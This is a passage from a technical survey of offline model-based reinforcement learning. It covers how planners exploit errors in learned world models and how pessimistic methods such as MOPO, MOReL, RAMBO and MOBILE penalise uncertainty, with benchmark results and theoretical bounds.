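Unrestricted search most likely did so well in 2021 because the data was varied. A DQN agent's training history ranges from bad play to good, with random exploration throughout. Atari games have at most 18 actions, so in 200 million frames the agent tries most actions in most kinds of situation. A search that departs from the latest policy therefore often stays within the data.

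The strategy game StarCraft II is a harder case because it has an enormous number of possible actions. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) used about 2.8 million recorded episodes from human games, which still leave most actions untried in most situations. In preliminary experiments with full MuZero Unplugged training, the policy quickly collapsed onto a few actions whose values were overestimated.

The researchers then examined the rounds of search one at a time. They trained a policy to imitate the human players, and searching with it at play time improved its results. Next they trained a new policy on the moves the search had chosen and searched again from that policy, using the same value estimates. The second search played worse than both the first search and the new policy without search. Later rounds had supplied much of the gain on the Atari logs, but the data here could support only one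 round.

The study's recommended agent imitates the human players during training and searches only at play time. Its Elo rating of 1578 was the highest of the six reference agents, and the same network without search was rated 1425. Two agents that learned without search had slightly better records against the game's built-in opponent.

*Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Kang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) compared eight algorithms on 26 tasks from two collections of logs. Methods that hold the policy near the data carried over better from one collection to the other. Unrestricted methods, including MuZero Unplugged, often failed on logs from a mixture of agents. A plausible explanation is that a few fixed agents leave gaps between their ways of behaving. DQN's training history is also a mixture of policies, but its gradual learning would fill in those gaps.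 This study and the ROSMO study share an author and a laboratory, so the StarCraft result is useful as evidence from elsewhere. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still describes offline MuZero as an open challenge, especially for continuous control in very random environments.

### When the planner collects the data

A similar mismatch can arise in agents that are still collecting data. TD-MPC2 plans three steps ahead and adds a value estimate for whatever comes later. That estimate assumes the policy network will choose the later actions, but the planner chooses the actions the agent takes while collecting data. If the policy network favours an overrated action that the planner avoids, the agent never takes that action and gets no data to correct the estimate.

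*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a graph of six states. Two are end states, and the value network overrates one of them. When the agent starts from the left, the planner always finds the best route and never visits the overrated end state, so the network's estimate stays wrong. When the agent later starts from the right, that estimate leads it to the worse end state. A policy that went to the state with the highest estimated value would have visited the overrated state at once and corrected the estimate.

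TD-MPC2's values exceeded the returns that the policy network earned by 15% for a simulated hopper with 4 action dimensions and by 231% for a trotting dog with 36. For a humanoid robot with 61, the error was 746% on a task with slopes and 2,159% on running.

Their remedy leaves the planner free and restricts the policy network. The network's loss becomes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a|s)+\beta\log\mu(a|s)\big],$$

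where $\mu$ is the planner's stored action distribution. The $\alpha$ term encourages variety and the $\beta$ term favours actions the planner might have taken, so the value network gets fewer questions about actions missing from the data. On 14 humanoid tasks, this more than doubled TD-MPC2's average final return. On seven dog and humanoid tasks from an easier suite, it was only slightly better on average. In a test on two tasks, a version that just imitated the planner did nearly as well as the full method, so most of the benefit there seems to come from staying near the data.

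*Bootstrap Off-policy with World Model* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same for an agent called BOOM. Its policy network maximises value and also imitates stored planner actions, giving more weight to those that the value network rates highly. The weighting matters because some of the stored actions come from early in training, when the planner was worse. The table compares BOOM's average returns with those of BMPC, which imitates the planner without maximising value.

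| Tasks | TD-MPC2 | BMPC | BOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven dog and humanoid tasks | 750 | 845 | 886 |
| Seven tasks with the 61-dimensional humanoid | 363 | 536 | 822 |

(These are averages of the paper's scores for each task. The averages printed in the paper are a little lower.)

The gains on the harder robot are large, though each score comes from only three training runs. These gains don't carry over directly to training on a fixed log. As Zhan and colleagues point out, the planner usually acts better than the policy network, so imitating it and seeking higher value lead to similar actions. The planner also keeps improving and supplying new data. Offline, the policy has to imitate the logged behaviour, and it has to depart further from that behaviour as it seeks higher value.

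### Searching around an existing policy

Lin and colleagues chose not to restrict the planner because they expected that to harm exploration. An agent that learns from a fixed log does not explore, so its planner can be restricted. *LePlanner* (2026), for example, keeps the world model frozen and fits a probability density to logged blocks of actions, given their context. It scores how unlikely a plan is under that density and penalises plans that score above a threshold, which comes from the 95th percentile of scores on real action blocks. Scoring whole blocks is sensible because the bad plans that Tian and colleagues found on Cube combined ordinary actions in sequences that the model mispredicted.

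The robot planner in *Back on Track*, from October 2026, stays close to a policy that is already in use. The policy normally controls the robot. A second network, trained on 200 recorded attempts per task, estimates whether the policy is still on course to finish. If it seems to have gone off course, the planner takes over briefly:

1. It asks the policy for its next ten actions.
2. It generates variations on them, using only the 13 directions (out of 60) that account for 98% of the variation in the recorded actions.
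3. It runs the cross-entropy method on these variations in the world model, executes the first few actions of the best plan, and returns control to the policy.

The planner scores predicted states by how likely the existing policy is to succeed from them. These estimates stay valid when the planner finds a better plan, because the existing policy still takes over after the planned steps.

On ten simulated manipulation tasks, with 300 paired trials each, success rose from 72.6% to 81.5%. The planner rescued about 45% of the attempts that would have failed (369) and ruined about 5% of those that would have succeeded (102). On a real robot arm opening a lunchbox, success rose from 40% in 120 trials to 60% in 50 trials. Every failure in those 50 trials came after the planner had intervened, so detecting trouble was not what limited success.

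On four of the simulated tasks, replacing the 13 directions with generic smooth noise lowered success from 80.9% to 76.2%. Two standard offline methods that trained a new policy from the same recordings reached only about 40%, compared with 65.2% for the original policy. The original policy is nearly deterministic, so the recordings contain few alternatives to learn from. Model errors still lowered success by a percentage point on one task, where the world model predicted successful grasps of a thin wine bottle that the robot sometimes knocked over.

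### What closeness costs and what it guarantees

A planner that has to stay close to the logged behaviour can't reach a much better policy that is far from it. Suppose the operator has always used setting *b*, which is worth 6.10, and the planner may use setting *a* at most 5% of the time. Even with a perfect model, the planner can achieve at most 6.15, while always using *a* is worth 7.06.

Lin and colleagues prove an inequality that puts a general limit on the gain. Rearranged, it is

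$$|J(\pi)-J(\pi')|\;\le\;\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi'(\cdot|s)\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards of at most 1, a planner that shifts no more than 1% of the probability in any state can't change the return by more than 2. The limit applies to losses as well as gains, which is the case for staying close. But it has to hold in every state the policies might visit, and an average penalty on logged states doesn't ensure that.

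Zhan and colleagues state a tighter bound. They claim that if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the planner's and the policy network's action choices is at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, the returns differ by at most $\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. However, their proof assumes that the two distributions over states and actions stay this close at every time step, which similar action choices don't guarantee. Suppose a planner always stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, and the policy network has a 1% chance per step of choosing an action that leads to a permanent dead end with no reward. The divergence is about 0.01, so with $\gamma=0.99$ the bound is about 14, but the true returns are 100 for the planner and about 50 for the policy network, a difference of about 50.

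Even a small change from the logged policy can lower the return. In the coin-toss example, *a* was worth 6 and *b* was worth 2, but the model valued them at 1 and 7, so an unrestricted planner lowered the return from 4 to 2. If the planner may choose *b* at most 60% of the time, it will choose *b* 60% of the time. The model predicts a return of $0.6\times 7+0.4\times 1=4.6$, but the actual return is $0.6\times 2+0.4\times 6=3.6$. The restriction reduces the loss relative to the logged policy from 2 to 0.4 but doesn't eliminate it.

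*Skill-JEPA* (2026) bounds the error of the model itself. Its planner searches over short learned action sequences, starting from a distribution designed to match that of the sequences in the data. On these first candidates, the model's average error for a single prediction is at most its error on the training data plus a penalty for any mismatch between the two distributions. The bound no longer applies directly once the planner refits its search distribution to the best candidates, as the cross-entropy method does after every round.

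A limit on distance from the logged policy also does not depend on how much data the log contains about each action. If the operator used *a* in 10% of a million recorded hours, the data would establish its effect very precisely, and a planner could safely use *a* all the time. A rule that lets the planner shift at most 5% of the probability would still cap its use of *a* at 15%, the same as if the log contained only ten hours.

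## Penalising or forbidding what the data do not cover

An engineer can limit how much a planner relies on the model where data are scarce, instead of limiting how far it may move from the logged policy. This requires estimating, without the real environment, where the model is wrong. Most methods do this with an ensemble, a set of neural networks trained on the same log from different random starting weights. The networks should make similar predictions where data are plentiful and may differ elsewhere.

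### MOPO: a penalty on the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, start from a mirror image of Ariq and Ahmad's identity for the error in a predicted return, again assuming that the model's rewards are right:

$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\hat\rho_\pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\tilde p}[v_\pi(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}[v_\pi(s')]\Big],$$

where $\hat\rho_\pi$ is now the policy's footprint in the model and $v_\pi$ its true value function. The bracket holds the error that Farahmand's value-aware loss measures. If a planner subtracted $\gamma$ times the size of this error from the reward at every step, its predicted return could never exceed the true one.

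However, an engineer with only a log knows neither $p$ nor $v_\pi$. The paper therefore replaces the error with a bound that doesn't involve values. For rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the error is at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the total variation distance between the true and modelled next-state distributions. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, a model that misplaces 1% of the probability incurs a penalty of 0.99 per step, almost the maximum reward. The bound also penalises errors that have no effect on value.

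Since nobody can compute the total variation distance offline either, the working algorithm uses a rough substitute:

1. Fit an ensemble to the log by maximum likelihood. Each network predicts a mean and a spread for the next state and the reward.
2. Starting from logged states, run the current policy in the model for a few steps.
3. Replace each predicted reward $\hat r$ with $\hat r-\lambda u(s,a)$, where $u$ is the largest spread that any network predicts.
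4. Update the policy on a mixture of logged and simulated transitions, and return to step 2.

The output is a policy, and the ensemble stays fixed while the policy trains. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes this as one iteration of MBPO, an online method that alternates between fitting a model and training a policy in it.

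The weak point is $u$, which measures how much noise each network predicts rather than how much the networks disagree. Setting *a* of the machine has a random result, so it would still be penalised even after a million logged hours had established its probabilities exactly. A network can also predict little noise and still be wrong. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator has no guarantee and leave the choice of the weight $\lambda$ to the user.

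On twelve logs from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, MOPO averaged 36.7, compared with 23.5 for MBPO, which has no penalty. The logs record three simulated robots (a half-cheetah, a hopper and a walker), and scores are scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. MOPO did worse than MBPO on a hopper log that included a million steps of expert behaviour, scoring 23.7 against 56.0, while imitating the log scored 111.9.

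MOPO did best where the task required leaving the logged behaviour. In one test, the log recorded a half-cheetah learning to run, and the new reward was for jumping while running. The best logged episode was worth 1,809 under the new reward, so a planner confined to the logged behaviour could not have matched the 4,017 that MOPO's policy earned. MBPO's policy earned 2,971. In a similar test, where a four-legged robot had to run at an angle, MOPO earned 2,531 and MBPO earned 14.

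### MOReL: an exit from unknown territory

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, replace the gradual penalty with a yes-or-no decision:

1. Fit four networks to the log, each predicting the next state.
2. For every logged state-action pair, compute the largest distance between any two of the four predictions. Set a threshold at the mean of these distances plus $\beta$ standard deviations.
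3. Build a pessimistic model. A pair below the threshold keeps its predicted outcome. A pair above it leads to an extra state called HALT, which has no exit and a reward lower than any in the log.
4. Plan in the pessimistic model, starting from a policy that imitates the log.

MOPO and MOReL treat a short risk differently. Suppose a safe route gives a reward of 1 per step, and another route has one doubtful step and then gives 2 per step. With $\gamma=0.99$, the routes are worth about 100 and 200. If MOPO subtracts a penalty of 5 for the doubtful step, its planner still takes the second route. MOReL's planner stays on the safe route if the model's uncertainty at that step is above the threshold, because HALT removes all the reward that would follow. The second route is better if the doubtful step is harmless, but not if the robot would fall over there.

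HALT has to be worse than anything the planner could otherwise expect. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar construction but ends the episode, with zero reward from then on. In a task that gives a reward of −1 at every step until the robot finishes, the planner could steer towards states the data do not cover, because ending the episode there would avoid further negative rewards.

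In the experiments, planning without HALT at first did about as well as some earlier offline methods, but after a few hundred policy updates its results got worse on three of the four robots. Kidambi and colleagues attribute this to exploitation of the model. With HALT the policy kept improving, and its return in the pessimistic model never substantially exceeded its true return. However, Kidambi and colleagues set the algorithm's parameters by running policies in the real environment, which an engineer with only a log can't do. The parameters include $\beta$ and the reward in HALT, and they chose that reward from four values between 30 and 200 below the lowest logged reward.

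### RAMBO: a model trained to lower the policy's value

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, avoid estimating uncertainty. After an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit, their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the model for a few steps from logged states.
2. Update the policy and its value network on logged and simulated data, to raise the policy's value.
3. Update the model to lower the policy's value while still fitting the log, by minimising

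$$\lambda\,\tilde v_\pi-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log\tilde p(s',r|s,a)\big].$$

Here $\tilde v_\pi$ is the policy's value in the model, averaged over starting states. Its gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r+\gamma\,\tilde v_\pi(s')-\tilde Q_\pi(s,a)\big)\,\nabla\log\tilde p(s',r|s,a)\Big],$$

where $\tilde Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the average value of taking action $a$ and then following the policy. The first factor is positive for outcomes better than this average, so step 3 makes them less likely and makes worse outcomes more likely. If every outcome has the same value, the factor is zero and the update leaves the prediction alone. RAMBO's pessimism is therefore decision-aware, even though it begins with an ordinary model.

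A one-step example shows how the two terms balance. Suppose an action succeeds 60% of the time, for a reward of 10, and the log shows exactly this rate. The policy always chooses the action, and $\lambda=0.01$. If the action makes up a fraction $f$ of the log, the model's chance of success $q$ minimises

$$0.1\,q-f\big(0.6\log q+0.4\log(1-q)\big).$$

$q$ falls only from 0.60 to 0.55 when the action makes up half the log, to about 0.06 when it makes up 1%, and to zero when it never appears.

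The result in this example depends on the action's share of the log, not the number of times it appears, because the likelihood term is an average over the log. This is a weakness because an action that makes up 1% of the log is treated the same whether it appears ten times or ten thousand times. Limits on distance from the logged policy have the same weakness. Lowering $\lambda$ for larger logs would correct it, but the practical algorithm uses a fixed $\lambda$.

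Removing the adversarial updates lowered RAMBO's average score on the twelve D4RL robot logs from 68.9 to 57.9. On some logs, though, Rigter and colleagues got their best results without adversarial training.

### Disagreement about states and disagreement about values

MOBILE, introduced by Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, returns to ensembles but compares their predictions in terms of value. For a simulated state and action, it computes the Bellman target under each network $i$,

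$$T_i(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\tilde p_i}\big[Q(s',\pi(s'))\big],$$

where $Q$ is the current value network. It subtracts a multiple of the spread of these targets from the target on which $Q$ trains, then improves the policy using the new $Q$, and repeats.

The difference from a state-based penalty shows up in a small example. Recall states *x* and *y*, each worth 5 under the logged policy. Add a state *w* worth 10 and a dead end *z* worth 0. An ensemble of two models predicts the results of three actions, with no immediate reward and no discounting:

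| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average value | Disagreement about states (total variation) | Disagreement about value (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* | *x* 90%, *y* 10% | *x* 10%, *y* 90% | 5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| *d* | *w* 90%, *z* 10% | *w* 10%, *z* 90% | 5 | 0.8 | 4 |
| *e* | *w* 40%, *z* 60% | *w* 40%, *z* 60% | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Action *c* is worth 5 whichever model is right, but action *d* is worth either 9 or 1, depending on the model. A state-based penalty gives both actions the same score, because both have an average value of 5 and a disagreement of 0.8. If $\lambda$ is below 1.25, the planner rates both above *e*, and if $\lambda$ is higher, it rejects both. A value-based penalty with a weight of 1 leaves *c* at 5 and lowers *d* to 1, so the planner picks *c*.

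*Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (Guo, Shao and Geng, 2022) had made the same objection to state-based penalties. Its alternative draws $N$ candidate models at each step and uses the one with the $k$-th lowest expected value. With two random draws from this ensemble and $k=1$, *c* keeps its value of 5. For *d*, three out of four possible pairs of draws include the model that predicts 1, so its value is $0.75\times1+0.25\times9=3$. This method beat earlier ones on 9 of 18 D4RL logs, with no tuning for individual tasks.

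The value-based penalty is decision-aware because it estimates how model error affects the Bellman update, which is the error that appears in MOPO's original identity. Sun and colleagues describe penalties based on next states as loose bounds on this error and report that their own measure is much closer to it.

But the penalty now depends on the current value function. Suppose the planner finds the better action at *x*, which raises the value of *x* to 9. The two models then value *c* at 8.6 and 5.4, so the average is 7 and the disagreement rises from zero to 1.6. The penalty should rise here, because the models' disagreement about *x* and *y* now affects their estimates of *c*. MOBILE updates the penalty by recomputing the targets, without refitting the ensemble.

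An error in the value network is more dangerous. If the network wrongly values the dead end *z* at 10, both models value *d* at 10, so the error raises the predicted value of *d* and also removes the penalty for disagreement. A state-based penalty would have stayed at 0.8. RAMBO similarly depends on the policy's value network, which it uses to decide which outcomes are bad.

These algorithms mostly start from models trained to predict whole states. Comparing values would matter even more for an ensemble of value-equivalent models. Such models can keep whatever probabilities of *x* and *y* their starting weights implied, so they would disagree about states where the difference has no effect on value, and a state-based penalty would count all of that disagreement. The hidden states of separately trained MuZero models couldn't even be compared, because each model has its own encoding, but their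 predicted values could. If a better policy gave *x* and *y* different values, the models would start to disagree about value just where training had left their probabilities undetermined. This follows from how the penalty works, but it requires the models to differ in those probabilities, and networks of the same design may all end up with the same wrong ones.

### Cheaper and steadier value penalties

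MOBILE estimates the spread of its targets from ten sampled next states, which makes the penalty noisy. Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir (2024) found in *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this noise considerably slows learning. Instead of sampling, their algorithm, MOMBO, treats the predicted next state as a normal distribution and passes its mean and variance through the value network one layer at a time.

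A linear layer with weights $\theta$ and bias $b$ turns a mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ into $\theta^\top\mu+b$ and $(\theta^2)^\top\sigma^2$, with each weight squared separately. The next operation, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. For a normal input, the mean afterwards is

$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)+\sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma),$$

and there is a similar formula for the variance. An input with mean 0 and variance 1 comes out with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. MOMBO treats the result as normal again and continues to the next layer. The whole calculation costs about as much as two passes through the network, where MOBILE needs ten. On a large set of benchmark tasks it learned faster than the sampling methods and reached similar final scores.

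To save computation, MOMBO ignores correlations between units in the same layer. As a result, it can penalise uncertainty about details that don't affect value, which value-based penalties are meant to avoid. Suppose two units compute the same function of an irrelevant detail and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The detail then has no effect on value, but MOMBO adds the two variances and still gets a positive uncertainty. Akgül and colleagues say that tracking the correlations as well takes far more computation and brings no matching benefit in practice.

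### Whether disagreement tracks error

All the ensemble methods rely on disagreement being high where the model is wrong. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether this holds for six measures of uncertainty about the next state. In one test, they trained an ensemble on one D4RL log and measured its errors on logs from other policies.

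A second test was closer to what a planner does. They trained policies in the model with no penalty, kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed each step from the model in the real simulator to find the true next state. The table gives rank correlations between uncertainty and squared prediction error for five of the measures. It omits the sixth, the ensemble variance, which is the square of the ensemble standard deviation and gave almost the same figures.

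| Measure of uncertainty | Half-cheetah: other logs | Half-cheetah: exploiting policies | Hopper: other logs | Hopper: exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest distance between predictions (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of the networks' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
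| Divergence of one network from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation combines the noise the networks predict with their disagreement about the mean. It was best or tied for best throughout, but the three leading measures were close. On the half-cheetah, all three tracked errors noticeably less well for policies that exploit the model, where they matter most for planning. On the hopper, they still tracked errors well for such policies.

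Lu and colleagues also tested the measures as alarms. The four good ones ranked a step from the worst 10% of errors above an ordinary step about 90% of the time. For the steps farthest from the log, they did so only 76% to 79% of the time. This helps a planner, because some of those distant predictions are accurate and a limit on distance would forbid even those. But for the worst 1% of errors, the measures' average precision was at most 0.27 (1 is perfect), so an alarm that caught most of them would also go off at many harmless steps.

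These correlations look much better than the results of Tian and colleagues, who found that most novelty scores barely separated failing plans from successful ones. But Lu's test mixes easy and hard steps from long simulated runs, while Tian's compares plans that a search has already selected because they look good. Even in Tian's test, penalising disagreement among copies of the model helped on the Wall task, though less than the round-trip check did.

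Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. If no run in the log touches the wall on the cart's track, every network in an ensemble may well predict that the cart keeps rolling when it reaches the wall, so their predictions would agree despite being wrong.

### Penalty weight and rollout length

Even a good measure of uncertainty needs the right weight, $\lambda$. MOPO's developers tried values of 1 and 5 for both $\lambda$ and the length of the simulated runs (rollouts). Lu and colleagues used an automatic search to choose both from much wider ranges, along with the uncertainty measure and the number of networks. The average score over twelve D4RL logs rose from 34.2 to 65.2. The table shows some of the results alongside MOPO's scores from the same code.

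| Log | Chosen $\lambda$ | Chosen rollout length | MOPO | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 37.3 | 42 | 17.3 | 69.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 39.1 | 43 | 24.9 | 105.8 |
| Walker, medium | 5.3 | 14 | −0.1 | 79.7 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 5.9 | 6 | 46.5 | 45.7 |

("Medium" logs come from a partly trained policy, and "medium-expert" logs add data from an expert.)

Most of MOPO's poor result on the hopper's medium-expert log came from its settings. Long rollouts worked with strong penalties because prediction errors came in spikes rather than building up steadily, and after a spike the simulated run often returned to states the model predicted well. If the penalty applies at the spikes, the rest of a long rollout is usable.

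The shape of the penalty also mattered. On the hopper, the ensemble's standard deviation did well as a penalty, but its variance never did. Both rank state-action pairs identically, so rank correlation can't distinguish them. Squaring makes large penalties larger relative to small ones, which changes what the planner avoids. MOPO's and MOReL's measures also take a maximum over the networks, so they tend to grow when the engineer adds more, and $\lambda$ then needs retuning.

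The search compared settings by their real returns, so these scores show what the method can achieve with tuning that an engineer with only a log could not do. A second experiment is a better guide to what that engineer would get. It used the same settings for every log: rollouts of 20 steps, the ensemble standard deviation, and a rule that adjusts $\lambda$ automatically during training. The average score was 49.0, still 43% above MOPO's.

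Models that work on images are also sensitive to the penalty's weight. *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (2022) added a disagreement penalty to DreamerV2, a world model that plans in a learned encoding. A weight of 10 worked for most logs, but logs of random behaviour needed 3 and one walking log needed 8.

Stopping each rollout when the model's uncertainty gets too high, instead of after a fixed number of steps, allows longer rollouts where the model is reliable. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) sets the limit at a chosen quantile of the model's uncertainty on the logged data, up to the maximum. This limit resembles MOReL's threshold, but crossing it does not send the rollout to a penalised state.

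### Benchmark results

Published scores are hard to compare because D4RL has had several versions, and methods tend to score higher on the later logs. Rigter and colleagues compared the main methods on the same version. The table averages the scores they report over the three robots for each kind of log, and over six mazes for AntMaze, where the only reward is for reaching the goal. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which uses no model, learns values directly from the log and lowers its value estimates for actions not in the log.

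| Logs | Imitation | CQL | MOPO | MOReL | RAMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random behaviour | 4.5 | 9.6 | 14.6 | 38.8 | 24.4 |
| Partly trained policy | 23.9 | 66.5 | 39.1 | 71.8 | 85.8 |
| Training history of that policy | 20.5 | 77.4 | 58.9 | 61.2 | 83.5 |
| Partly trained policy plus expert | 51.4 | 102.3 | 25.2 | 85.9 | 81.8 |
| AntMaze | 20.0 | 50.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.2 |

The models helped most when the logged behaviour was poor or varied. Planning in a model can combine pieces of bad behaviour into something better, which imitation can't do. When the log contained expert behaviour, CQL did better than all three. CQL also did better on expert data from a simulated hand twirling a pen, scoring 107.0 against 50.6 for the version of MOPO that Lu and colleagues had tuned.

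For RAMBO's figures, Rigter and colleagues chose the best of three settings for each log by its returns in the real environment. When they instead chose the settings offline, from the size and stability of the value estimates, the average over the twelve robot logs fell from 68.9 to 65.5. That is still slightly above MOReL's 64.4, so RAMBO depends less on access to the real environment than readers might infer from its best scores.

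The clearest failure was on AntMaze. MOPO and MOReL scored zero in every maze, and imitating the logged behaviour did better than RAMBO on average. Rigter and colleagues suggest that the model-based planners are too aggressive and run into walls. If so, the penalties did not prevent the same kind of error as the omitted wall on the cart's track, even though the learned models were trained on far more data.

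MOBILE then improved on earlier methods on most tasks in D4RL and in NeoRL, a second offline benchmark. Work in 2025 and 2026 has continued to change where uncertainty is used. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies MOPO's reward penalty to real robots and combines it with PPO, a training method that limits how far each update can move the policy. *VIPO* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) argues that the usual uncertainty estimates can be unreliable and includes value estimates in the training of the model. This makes the model itself decision-aware, whereas MOBILE uses values only when it penalises an ordinary model's predictions.

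## What pessimistic methods guarantee, and on what assumptions

MOPO, MOReL and their successors work well on some logs and badly on others, and most of them need tuning. The theorems behind them show that a planner cannot exploit the model, however hard it searches, provided the learner's uncertainty estimates are correct.

### A lower bound that holds for every policy

Let $\mathcal U$ be an uncertainty set, meaning all the models that the log does not rule out. For each policy, take the lowest return that any of these models predicts:

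$$\underline J(\pi)=\min_{m\in\mathcal U}J_m(\pi).$$

A pessimistic planner picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest $\underline J$. If the true model is in $\mathcal U$, then $\underline J(\pi)\le J(\pi)$ for every policy, because the minimum includes the true model. For any comparator policy $\pi'$ it follows that

$$J(\pi')-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi')-\underline J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi')-\underline J(\pi').$$

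The first step replaces the true return of $\hat\pi$ with a lower bound. The second holds because the planner chose $\hat\pi$ over $\pi'$. The remaining term is the amount by which the worst case undervalues the comparator $\pi'$, which depends only on how wrong the models in $\mathcal U$ are about the states and actions $\pi'$ visits. It therefore doesn't matter which states and actions $\hat\pi$ visits.

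The optimizer's curse gets worse as a planner compares more policies. A pessimistic method's lower bounds can fail only if the true model lies outside its set of models, and this doesn't depend on which policies the planner considers. If the set contains the true model with probability 95%, all the lower bounds hold together with probability at least 95%, however many policies the planner compares.

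The pessimistic planner still mistakenly passes over good policies whose value the logged data leaves uncertain. But the policy it picks can't do worse than the planner predicted.

### Covering one good policy instead of all policies

Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, turned this argument into a theorem about data. Their algorithm, constrained pessimistic policy optimization (CPPO), starts from a class $\mathcal M$ of candidate models. It keeps every model whose average log-likelihood on the log comes within a small margin of the best, and then plans for the worst model it has kept. Suppose the true model is in $\mathcal M$, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the log holds $n$ independent transitions. Then with probability at least $1-\eta$, for every comparator $\pi'$ at once,

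$$J(\pi')-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{c_1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi')\,\ln(c_2|\mathcal M|/\eta)}{n}}\,,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants and $C(\pi')$ measures how well the log covers the comparator:

$$C(\pi')=\max_{m\in\mathcal M}\frac{\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\rho_{\pi'}}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p_m,p)^2\big]}{\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\nu}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p_m,p)^2\big]}\,.$$

The numerator is a model's squared total variation error on the comparator's footprint, and the denominator is its error on the data distribution $\nu$.

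The proof bounds the last expression in the argument above. By the averaged simulation lemma, a model's error in the comparator's return is at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ times its average error on the comparator's footprint. The coefficient $C(\pi')$ relates that average error to the model's error on the data. Any model that passes the likelihood test has a squared error on the data of order $\ln|\mathcal M|/n$.

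Four times as much data halves the bound. Squaring the number of candidate models raises it by at most 41%. The horizon matters most, since going from $\gamma=0.9$ to $\gamma=0.99$ multiplies the bound by 100, and offsetting that takes 10,000 times as much data. The bound doesn't depend on the number of policies, so the comparator can even be a policy that bases its actions on the whole history. For infinite classes, Uehara and Sun replace $|\mathcal M|$ with a measure of how many small brackets it takes to cover the class.

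Planning without pessimism requires a log with much broader coverage. Ross and Bagnell's bound for a model fitted once to a batch depends on how well the log covers the planner's own policy, so the log has to cover every policy the planner might return. In the earlier numerical example, this dependence made the bound at least 18. If every model in its uncertainty set were as accurate on the same data as the example's model, a pessimistic planner would lose at most 0.09.

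The coefficient $C(\pi')$ is at most the largest ratio of how often the comparator visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data, and it can be much smaller. For example, if the only unknown about a cart is the friction of its wheels, a log from the left half of the track is enough to determine the friction and therefore the cart's behaviour on the right half, even though the log contains no data from there.

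That example also shows why the theorem needs realizability, the assumption that $\mathcal M$ contains the true model. Suppose the track has a wall on the right that no logged run touched. If the class includes models with walls in various places, the log can't rule out a wall on the right, so the pessimistic planner correctly goes left and takes the small reward. If the models in the class differ only in friction, every model consistent with the log lets the cart through. The planner then goes right and gets stuck, and the theorem doesn't apply because $\mathcal M$ doesn't contain the true model.

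CPPO assumes the rewards are known. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) extends the same worst-case argument to rewards learned from people's choices between pairs of trajectories. Its bound is the sum of a transition-model term, which shrinks as the log grows, and a reward-model term, which shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. Collecting more comparisons therefore can't make up for having too little logged data.

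### The theorems for MOPO and MOReL

MOPO and MOReL work with a single model, so they have to get the lower bound from an estimate of that model's error. Yu and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is that every policy's true value function equals a constant $c$ times some function in a class $\mathcal F$. The second is that the learner has an error estimate $u$ satisfying, at every state and action,

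$$u(s,a)\;\ge\;\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big|\mathbb E_{s'\sim\tilde p}[f(s')]-\mathbb E_{s'\sim p}[f(s')]\Big| .$$

If the penalty weight is $\lambda=\gamma c$, the penalised return is a lower bound on the true return for every policy, and MOPO's policy satisfies

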